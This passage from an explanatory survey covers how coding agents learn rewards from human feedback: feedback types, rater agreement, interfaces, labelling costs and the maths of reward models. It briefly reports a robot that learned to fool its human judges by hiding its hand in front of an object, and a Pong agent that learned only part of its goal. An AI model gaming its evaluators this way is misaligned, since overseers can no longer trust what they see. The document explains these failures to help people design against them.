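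The formalism is useful for language, though, because it takes into account what the person could have said instead. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves has obeyed, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The developer's remark works similarly. An agent that reads the format file and rearranges the columns anyway has technically checked the file first, but the developer would have had little reason to ask for the check without expecting the agent to act on what it found.

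The choice between types of feedback can also be informative. If the developer could have written a correction but hit the stop button instead, the problem was probably urgent. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice* and suggest that agents learn from it too.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the sum in the formula is hard to compute for demonstrations, because each one is a choice from a huge and possibly infinite set of trajectories. It proposes treating feedback as an ordering of trajectories from worse to better, which avoids listing every alternative. The choice formalism is still used, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which treats a correction as a comparison between the agent's trajectory and the improved version.

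### Learning from several types at once

A simulation by Jeon and colleagues suggests that the most useful type of feedback changes as the agent learns. A program tried to work out the right reward for navigating grid worlds, and in each of ten rounds it could request a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when the program knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. InstructGPT's training followed the same order. But the simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment measures how much information each type of feedback could carry, rather than how much real people would provide.

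Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving tasks. For each type, they generated 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on them and trained an agent with that reward model. Besides ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, they tested *descriptions*, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups.

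The two types of feedback based on groups generally produced the best agents, and other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The ranking varied, and demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those trained on ratings or comparisons.

This is good evidence that comparisons aren't inherently superior, but weak evidence for asking people for descriptions. The computer produced each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations, and no person can look up that average. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. Using 10,000 examples of every type also ignores people's time, since 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer than 10,000 clicks.

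A further experiment combined all six types of feedback by averaging the scores of the six reward models. The average worked as well as the best single type for one running robot, but no better than a typical single type for a walking robot.

Combining separately trained reward models may be part of the problem, because their scores can be on different scales. Baur and colleagues instead learned one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. For each type of feedback, they specified how its likelihood depends on the reward. A stop, for example, becomes more likely as the agent's mistakes accumulate. They then searched for rewards that made all the feedback likely.

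They tested this on three grids and three simple control tasks, using a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores about 100. On one grid, averaging separate reward models scored 54.9, while learning from all the feedback together scored 100. Combining all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best score in four of the six tasks. At landing a simulated spacecraft, the combination scored 93.5, while demonstrations alone scored 115.7.

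Some of the advantage of combining feedback types came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same number of examples, combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative type was often better. A demonstration and a click each counted as one example, so the methods received equal numbers of examples but did not require equal human effort.

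The most useful result for developers may be that the combined method tolerated some types of unreliable feedback much better than others. When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, it kept at least 90% of its performance on two of the grids, whereas methods that used only the corrupted type fell to as little as 10%. But it kept only 38% to 50% when demonstrations were corrupted. If these results carry over to coding agents, a developer should spend more effort checking the example trajectories than removing every error from the other types of feedback.

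These studies all used simulated feedback, usually generated with the same kind of formula that the learner used to interpret it. Even the corrupted feedback followed simple rules. Real people make systematic mistakes that may affect several types of feedback at once. Someone who doesn't know about the accounts software would approve the rearranged columns in a comparison, give them a good rating and perhaps rearrange them in a demonstration too.

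### Ratings against comparisons

Researchers have tested ratings and comparisons with real people only in small studies. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people without expert knowledge trained simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds.

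People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants said in questionnaires that comparisons were more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

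People made ratings faster than comparisons, but each comparison covers two clips, so they judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. The study allowed only two ratings, good and bad, so a rating carried at most one bit of information (the answer to a single yes-or-no question), the same as a comparison. The study is therefore a fair test of whether people can rate quickly, but not of whether a finer scale helps. In a separate test of scales with two to eight levels, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. This is only weak evidence, because the test used a single expert, who was one of the researchers.

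Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested finer ratings with a new training method. With simulated feedback, their agents reached higher final scores on four of six robot tasks than agents trained with three comparison-based methods. Each method received the same number of ratings or comparisons, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods. However, a program assigned the ratings from the true reward, and people are unlikely to be that consistent.

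The same researchers asked eight people to rate robot clips and let them choose how many levels to use. Some used four levels and others as many as twelve. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. They also reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that people can cope with ratings, but nobody in it made comparisons, so it doesn't show that people find ratings easier than comparisons.

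### Whether comparisons deserve to be the default

Pairwise comparisons became the default partly because researchers assumed that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was true in some domains, and InstructGPT's success with rankings gave later developers a method to copy. Comparisons are also convenient for engineers because the interface needs only two buttons, each click is almost directly usable as a training label, and the mathematics is simple.

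The best argument for comparisons is that raters don't need to share a scale. When one person uses four levels and another uses twelve, a score of 4 means different things, so a developer who pools their ratings has to correct for the difference. If both people prefer the same fix, it doesn't matter how strict they are. This advantage matters more for projects with dozens of contractors than for an agent that learns from one developer.

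It is less clear whether people are also more consistent when they compare clips than when they rate them. White and colleagues did not measure whether people gave the same answer when they saw the same clips again. They expected ratings to drift as people got tired, but fatigue could affect comparisons too, particularly when the two options are nearly identical. The evidence on whether comparing is simpler is also mixed, since their participants found rating less demanding.

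Comparisons also leave out useful information. A developer who sees two bad fixes can choose the less bad one but can't reject both, so the reward model never learns that neither was acceptable. A plain comparison also doesn't record how much better one fix is. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models were better when people marked how strongly they preferred an option than when they simply chose one. Ratings have the opposite weakness, because two fixes rated "good" get the same label even if one is clearly better.

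*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons between answers to the same request can't always show which agent is best for a user, no matter how many a developer collects. Suppose one coding agent is better at fixing exports and another is better at fixing login pages. Two shops agree on this, so they answer every comparison identically. But one shop cares mostly about exports and the other about logins, so they want different agents. Since their data are the same, any training method will produce the same agent for both, and at least one shop will get the wrong one. To tell the shops apart, the developer would have to ask how much each kind of task matters to them.

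Comparisons are harder to collect for agents. A second clip takes a rater one or two more seconds, but a second coding trajectory may contain dozens of commands and edits. Both attempts must also be at the same task, which ruled out ordinary pairwise comparisons in DeepMind's playhouse. Normal use usually produces only one attempt, and a developer who wants the export fixed won't want to wait for a second one just to compare them.

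Comparisons still make sense for choosing between two finished fixes to the same bug, especially when both are fairly good. To recover much of the information that comparisons leave out, the interface could also ask whether the better fix is good enough to merge, which takes one more click, and offer an optional box for what the agent should have done differently. Most raters will probably leave the box empty, but a remark like the one about the format file would be worth the effort of interpreting.

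## Collecting feedback: raters, interfaces and timing

After deciding what kind of feedback to ask for, a developer must find people to give it, show them the agent's work and choose when to ask. Metz and colleagues drew seven criteria for good feedback from the papers they surveyed, which are a useful checklist for the whole process.

### Seven criteria for good feedback

| Criterion | What it means | How to measure it |
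|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | People can communicate what they intend | Ask how satisfied they are, count the extra comments they write, and see which type of feedback they pick when they have a choice |
| Ease | Giving feedback takes little time, effort or special knowledge | Time each answer and use a workload questionnaire during the session |
| Definiteness | The system has an exact record of the feedback and of how sure the person was | Check what the interface logs, and ask raters for their confidence |
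| Context independence | The answer would be the same in other circumstances | Vary the options and the order, and record what the rater knew |
| Precision | Repeated judgements of the same thing match | Show some items twice |
| Unbiasedness | Errors don't all lean the same way | Compare answers with a reference set whose correct answers are known |
| Informativeness | The answer improves the reward model | Train several reward models and see whether new feedback reduces their disagreement |

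Improving feedback on one criterion often makes it worse on another. A free text box, for example, makes feedback more expressive but harder to give and less definite. Using several sources of feedback can offset the bias of any one of them, but it adds variance because the sources disagree.

Much of Metz and colleagues' advice on improving feedback is based on reasoning rather than experiments. For example, they expect comparisons to be the most consistent type of feedback. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) supports this with an experiment on judging computer-generated gestures, in which reliability between raters was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Comparisons were also about six seconds faster per page. However, the people who judged robot clips for White and colleagues were faster at rating, so speed probably depends on the material.

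Precision is much easier to check than bias, because the developer only has to repeat a question. But raters who all lack the same knowledge, such as what the accounts software needs, can consistently give the same wrong answer. To detect this, the developer needs a reference set made with someone who knows the right answers, such as 20 past fixes whose effects the accounts department has checked.

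### How often raters agree

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's in two chatbot pipelines from 2022. OpenAI screened its raters for agreement, while Anthropic chose people who wrote well, so the lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic's raters were worse.

Raters agree about agents and their work anywhere from less than half the time to almost always, depending largely on the question. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, pairs of raters judging whether a piece of work met one specific criterion agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance.

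People also agree fairly well on whether an agent finished its task. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged attempts by three computer-use agents and agreed on 89% to 99% of them, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. If chance agreement is about 50%, the phone-agent labels in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* have a kappa of roughly 0.77, at the lower end of this range.

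Broader judgements produce more disagreement. Experts who compared whole work products for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, agreed 71% of the time. *MKA* used the same agreement measure, so the two figures are roughly comparable, although the tasks and raters differed. The greater disagreement on broad judgements is a good reason to ask several narrow questions instead of one broad one. However, experts may disagree about which criteria matter, and how much, as often as they did about whole products.

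The hardest question for raters is where an agent went wrong. To build *LongRCA Bench*, a benchmark of long failed trajectories, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science to find the earliest error that caused each failure and was never repaired. The trajectories in the final benchmark averaged 156 steps. Pairs of students named the same step 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. They agreed on which part of the system was responsible only 66.1% of the time. A developer who wants to reward individual steps therefore can't assume that two careful raters will blame the same step.

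Labels for *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, look much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94. Two people labelled each failed trajectory, but both started from the same AI-written draft. The students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* also had AI help, but only factual summaries that did not suggest a cause. The coding trajectories were also shorter, at 42 steps on average, so the draft may not explain the whole difference. Still, two people correcting the same draft are not fully independent, so a developer who uses drafts should have some trajectories labelled without them.

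### What the raters are there for

Whether disagreement among raters is a problem depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can stand in for the designers, judging as the designers would if they had time. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community wants. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

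| Role | Whom to hire | A question about the coding agent | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins for the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Does this edit follow our style rules? | Treat it as noise, and overrule raters who are wrong |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Will the accounts software still read this file? | Investigate, or take the majority view if the raters are competent |
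| Evidence about preferences | A representative group, or people who know the group well | Would our developers want the agent to ask first? | Record the split, such as 60 to 40 |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the people affected | May the agent open customers' orders while it looks for a bug? | Apply a fair decision rule and accept the result |

The way to check raters' work also depends on their role. For raters who stand in for the designer, the designer's own answers are a good test. Using that test on a representative sample would remove people whose differing views the sample was meant to include. High agreement is a good sign when raters stand in for the designer or judge facts, but there is no reason to expect it when they report their own preferences.

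InstructGPT mostly treated raters as stand-ins for OpenAI's researchers, using 75% agreement with them as a soft cut-off in recruitment. Anthropic's 2022 pipeline mostly let raters define "helpful" and "harmless" themselves, which Coyne reads as treating them as a source of evidence. Neither company was entirely consistent. OpenAI, for example, told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement rates. This is plausible, but Coyne doesn't test it. An experiment that varied only the instructions could do so fairly cheaply.

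Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting on factual questions, but only if raters are right more often than not. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding raters who don't know about the accounts software would therefore make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, so it would be more useful to ask one person from accounts.

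Coyne recommends splitting judgements by subject and running a separate process for each. This costs more and doesn't settle how to weigh the results against each other. It seems manageable for a coding agent, because different people are already responsible for different questions. The lead developer can decide on style, and the accounts department can report what its software needs. The issue of who has the authority to decide will come up less often than for a chatbot with millions of users, but the question about customers' orders affects people who had no part in choosing the agent.

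Another open question is whether the person who made a request should also judge the response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a concern that requesters may reward a model for agreeing with them. With the export bug, however, the developer knows what the short request meant, while an outside rater has to guess. Using both would help separate the two problems, with the developer judging whether the agent understood the request and a colleague judging the quality of the code.

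### Pay, attention and fatigue

Many developers buy judgements from specialist companies that organise the raters. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first batches are partly for calibration, and the developer usually has to discard more of them than of later batches. Developers need to book work on popular subjects, such as coding, weeks ahead.

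It is hard to tell from that price what raters earn. One of the few clear figures comes from academic research. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paid participants £6 for a session of about 30 minutes, or £12 an hour. Lambert lists the effect of raters' workplaces on the data as an open question for the industry. How raters are paid matters for quality as well as fairness, because a flat fee per task pays the most per hour to people who read the least.

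Even expert raters may skim. In *Howzat?* (2024), educators compared hints for beginning programmers, and the researchers checked how long each choice took against a typical reading speed of 238 words per minute. They concluded that participants were probably not fully reading most of the hints, though some of the speed may have come from recognising hints they had already seen. The educators still agreed with each other more than the researchers expected, so high agreement does not prove that raters read carefully. They may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as favouring longer answers or deciding from the opening words, both of which Lambert mentions. Raters of a coding agent might similarly judge a trajectory by its closing summary.

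There is less direct evidence on fatigue. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, completion times did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the session. This is weak evidence that people stayed alert, because a tired rater might slow down or speed up by clicking without looking.

A master's thesis by Mortágua (2025), *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, describes a program that assigns items to raters according to their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The program reduced labelling errors, but the raters were simulated, and Mortágua assumed that fatigue would lower their performance by 2% or 4%. The experiment shows that such a program could make use of information about fatigue if fatigue had that effect, but it doesn't measure how much fatigue affects real people. Developers could test this with their own raters by repeating a few items at the start and end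 of a shift and checking whether the answers change.

### Breaking long outputs into claims

Lambert calls the design of feedback interfaces more of an art than a science, because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface affect people's answers. Shi and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests, using their interface DxHF, which helps people compare two long chatbot responses. A language model splits each response into short claims, each with one piece of information. Claims that matter less to the user's question appear in lighter text, and lines connect similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still read the original text.

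The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display, with the order of the two interfaces varied. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the existing label in a public preference dataset from Anthropic.

| | Ordinary display | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 160 participants | 61.6% | 66.3% |
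| Gain among the 138 who were less certain | n/a | 6.4 points |
| Average time per comparison | n/a | 18 seconds longer |

Guessing would score 50%, so the gain of 4.7 percentage points raised accuracy from 11.6 points above chance with the ordinary display to 16.3 with DxHF. If the errors were random, each DxHF answer would carry about twice as much information as an ordinary one. The extra time would then be worthwhile whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than 18 seconds, which seems likely for responses of at least five sentences.

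The result has several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues used only ten comparison tasks, none of which required specialist knowledge, and excluded people who answered in under ten seconds. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched an earlier label. Those labels came from Anthropic's early work, in which agreement was only about 63%, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable differences of opinion. They also did not train a model on the answers, so it is unclear how much the better feedback would improve one.

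A smaller test with 36 people compared versions of the interface to find out which features helped. The full interface scored 66.7%, the version without links 65.7% and the version without faded text about 63%. Each person made three comparisons with each version, for 108 per version, so the first two scores differ by one answer. However, participants rated the full version more useful, at 4.31 out of 5 against 3.94 and 3.81.

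A similar interface could help with coding agents. Instead of a long list of edits, the rater might see "corrected the loop", "added a test" and "moved two columns". The rater would easily notice the third item and might ask why it was there. But if the language model leaves it out or fades it as irrelevant, the rater is less likely to notice it than with the raw edits. One sensible precaution comes from the rules for *LongRCA Bench*, which let annotators use AI summaries to navigate the record but required them to support every label with evidence from the original. Shi and colleagues also warn that their design is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and it is probably also unsuitable for judging whether a code change is easy to read as a whole.

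### When to ask

An interface can prompt people for feedback at set moments or let them volunteer it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects from crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot delivered and removed the crates, crossing paths with two other robots. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

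One group could open a feedback panel whenever they wanted, while the other saw it automatically after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. In the panel, participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires, including one on how safe they had felt.

| | Volunteered | Prompted |
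|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 23 | 21 |
| Average number of answers | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |
| Link with perceived safety | Clear | Close to zero |

Prompting produced more feedback, with no clear difference in mental workload or in the time people spent on each answer. But the prompted answers were almost unrelated to how safe people felt. In the group that volunteered feedback, a participant who scored one unit higher on the normalised safety scale had about three times the odds of giving a thumbs-up. In the prompted group, the odds hardly changed with the safety score. This difference between the groups was estimated at 1.0 on the model's log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

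This is useful evidence against judging a feedback system by the number of answers it collects, which was the most common measure of feedback in the 20 human-robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed. It is weaker evidence that volunteering is better in general, for several reasons:

- **The prompt came at a flattering moment.** It appeared when the robot had just completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. A prompt at a random moment might have worked better.
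- **The question was easy to answer "yes".** The robots stopped automatically before they could collide, so the distance was always technically sufficient even if it felt too close. The question also didn't ask whether the participant felt safe, which is what the questionnaire measured.
- **Four people gave no feedback.** Of the 48 who finished, the researchers excluded these four without saying which group they belonged to. People who never see a prompt can more easily stay silent. If all four were volunteers, 15% of that group contributed nothing, and including them would lower its average to about 4.5 answers.
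- **The sample was small.** The participants came from the researchers' own institute, and nobody trained a robot on the feedback to see which kind worked better.

Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to physical danger than prompted feedback, but the evidence is poor. The credible interval for the difference includes zero, and the published coefficients appear to show the opposite, with greater danger to the participant linked to slightly fewer thumbs-up in the prompted group but not among the volunteers.

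A pop-up after every task a coding agent finishes would ask for feedback just after the tests have passed, when the agent looks its best. A better design might keep a feedback button available throughout the task and record which step the agent was on when the developer pressed it. The interface could also ask for feedback after a small random sample of steps, which would help show whether developers who don't press the button usually approve of the agent's work or are just busy.

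### A labelling budget

People can judge short robot clips quickly. White and colleagues' participants made 8.7 comparisons a minute, and at that pace 5,000 comparisons would take just under ten hours.

An agent's trajectory takes much longer. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three experienced data scientists review trajectories from customer-service and coding agents, which took about 20 and 30 minutes each. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, each comparison needs two new trajectories, and one person judges each pair:

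5,000 comparisons × 2 trajectories × 20 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours

This is roughly 350 times as long as for the robot clips, and it may be an underestimate, because the data scientists only checked errors that an AI judge had already flagged and didn't have to search for ones it had missed. In *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent trajectories with labelled errors, examining every step of a coding trajectory took 40 minutes, or about two hours including four rounds of checking. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), who were given an AI judge's assessment of each trajectory, spent 8 to 12 minutes on each one.

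The table applies these times to 5,000 comparisons. It uses the $20 an hour that *MAADBench* (2026) assumes for labelling, and excludes recruitment, training and vendors' fees.

| What the rater does | Minutes per trajectory | Total hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews it with an AI assessment attached | 10 | 1,700 | $33,000 |
| Checks flagged errors, customer service | 20 | 3,300 | $67,000 |
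| Checks flagged errors, coding | 30 | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Examines every step, coding | 40 | 6,700 | $133,000 |
| Examines every step, with four rounds of checking | 120 | 20,000 | $400,000 |

None of these studies timed people comparing two trajectories, so the totals are rough. *GDPval* timed experts comparing finished work products, and each comparison took over an hour. Experienced programmers also usually earn far more than $20 an hour. At $100, the 3,300 hours would cost about $330,000.

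Ranking several attempts at the same task can save time. A rater who reviews and ranks four attempts produces six comparisons, one for each pair. At 20 minutes per review, 5,000 comparisons would then take about 1,100 hours. But these comparisons are not independent, and a rater who misreads one attempt can get three of the six wrong.

Twenty raters working 30 hours a week would need five and a half weeks to complete the original 3,300 hours, and the agent may have changed by then. Lambert stresses that judgements are most useful when they concern outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Collecting judgements in weekly batches, and using each batch before ordering the next, is therefore safer.

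Most developers will have much less time than this. In 100 hours, a colleague could review about 300 trajectories at 20 minutes each. Choosing them at random would waste much of that time if most are obvious successes or failures. One option that Metz and colleagues describe is to train several reward models on the judgements collected so far and ask people about the trajectories on which the models' predictions differ most.

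## Turning judgements into a reward

Each judgement records which of two attempts the rater chose, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every attempt. Most reward models turn these choices into numbers using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

In the version for agents, the reward model is a neural network that takes in one step of behaviour and returns a number. The score S of a segment is the sum of these numbers over its steps. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two segments into the probability that a rater prefers segment 1:

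P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with two options and β = 1. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

At first the network's numbers are arbitrary. Training adjusts them to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the formula predicts the raters' answers:

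loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater chose segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose segment 2, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are 0.5. If the segments have scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scoring segment and 1.31 when they chose the other, so an unexpected answer changes the network more than an expected one.

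Raters never score individual steps. But if they consistently prefer segments in which the agent runs the tests, whatever else those segments contain, the network can lower its loss by assigning test runs a higher reward.

People also press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. For scores of 2 and 1, this lowers the probability only from 0.73 to 0.71, but when the scores are far apart, it makes a mistaken answer count for much less. If they differ by 10, an answer favouring the lower-scoring clip adds 3.0 to the loss instead of 10.0.

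Even a modest share of wrong answers can ruin training. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button, using comparisons from a program that deliberately got some wrong. With an existing method of learning from comparisons, the arm succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 2.3% when 15% were wrong. When the researchers instead started from a rough hand-written reward and used the comparisons only to learn a correction to it, success rose to 98.8% and 46%, respectively. For a coding agent, a developer could similarly start from the test results and use people's judgements to correct them.

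### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If the network adds 2 to the reward for every step, two segments of equal length gain the same total, and no prediction changes. Comparisons of equal-length segments therefore can't show whether an ordinary step should earn a small positive or a small negative reward.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters when an agent can end a task early. Suppose the reward is −1 for each step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best plan is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward fits the comparisons equally well, but it makes each step worth +1, so the best plan is never to arrive.

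Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episodes of variable length. That is harder with a coding agent, which decides when it has finished. The developer can instead give each attempt a single score, as InstructGPT's training did for each answer, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how the attempts compare. A developer who wants a reward for every step has to set the constant another way, such as by using comparisons between segments of different lengths.

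### The 2017 experiments

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the agent practised using the current reward model while contractors compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model kept learning from their answers. The contractors received brief instructions for each task, and those judging Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Contractors could choose a clip, declare a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the researchers discarded the pairs they couldn't judge.

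Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, roughly a thousandth of the previous section's lowest estimate for comparing coding trajectories.

Because these tasks already had a reward function, the researchers could hide it from the agent and use it to check the results. They also tested a simulated teacher, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

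| Tasks | Simulated teacher against the true reward | People against the simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated control tasks | Slightly better than the true reward with 1,400 answers | Between half as efficient and equally efficient on most tasks, but clearly better for a four-legged robot |
| Seven Atari games | Matched or came close in *BeamRider* and *Pong* with 3,300 answers, learned more slowly in *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and never caught up in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* | Similar or slightly worse in most games, often comparable to a simulated teacher giving 40% fewer answers |

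Human feedback worked best when people rewarded useful intermediate steps. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. In the racing game *Enduro*, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the true reward.

These experiments showed that a few hours of quick judgements can train an agent on tasks of this kind. The smaller differences between people and the simulated teacher are less reliable, because each result with people came from a single training run. One of the researchers also gave the feedback for two of the eight control tasks.

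The researchers then trained behaviours that had no existing reward function, again giving the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant result.

The method asked about the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed most. In further tests with simulated answers, this worked worse in some tasks than choosing pairs at random, so it may not be the best way for a developer to use a small labelling budget.

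Collecting all the answers at the start of training caused bigger problems. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal.

OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to fool its human judges instead. It held its hand in front of the object, which from the camera's angle looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

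These two failures need different remedies. In *Pong*, the reward model had too little data on later behaviour, so new comparisons would have helped. With the grasping robot, people were approving of the wrong behaviour, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake.

### Whether people add up rewards

The formula assumes that people judge a segment by its total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge it by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

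Suppose every step costs the coding agent 1, and it is five steps from a finished fix for the export bug. In one three-step segment, it makes direct progress and ends two steps from the finish. In another, it reads three irrelevant files and is still five steps away. When actions have predictable results, regret is:

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that point on. Here it equals the negative of the number of steps remaining.

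| | Direct progress | Irrelevant files |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −3 | −3 |
| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) | −2 | −5 |
| Regret | −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 | −5 − (−3 − 5) = 3 |
| Probability of preference, by summed reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of preference, by regret | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The probabilities in the last row come from the same logistic formula, with the difference in regret instead of the difference in summed reward. Most people would surely prefer the agent that made progress.

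To test the two formulas, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a simple delivery game, with the rewards described as dollar amounts. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means regret gave people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57%, and summed reward 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

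The advantage of regret was largest when data were scarce. With training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula produced a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward formula did. With 180 or more comparisons, both formulas always produced such a reward. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward formula. Without them, that formula did worse than choosing actions at random.

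Regret also differs from summed reward when the agent gets lucky. If the agent edits the code without running the tests and happens to be right, summed reward reflects the good result, while regret reflects the poor decision. Rewarding the decision is probably better for a developer who wants the agent to have reliable habits.

However, regret is hard to use for a coding agent. The training program has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward it considers, which is feasible on a small grid but not in a large repository. The rater also has to recognise a good decision, and someone who doesn't know where the bug is may not realise that three files are irrelevant.

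*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which raters use what they see in a segment to anticipate what comes next, without assuming perfect behaviour. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to models that reason step by step. An unfinished solution has earned no reward yet, but people can tell whether it is heading towards a correct answer. An unfinished bug fix is similar if only the final tests give a reward.

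### Mistaking a means for an end

If people look ahead when they judge, a reward model based on summed reward will learn the wrong thing from their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret, in which the reward model learns how each action compares with the best one available. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that an agent maximising this quantity should still learn equivalent optimal behaviour.

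A different misreading of people's judgements can do much more harm. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of the situation it ends in. They prove that a reward model that scores situations can then mistake a situation's future value for its immediate reward.

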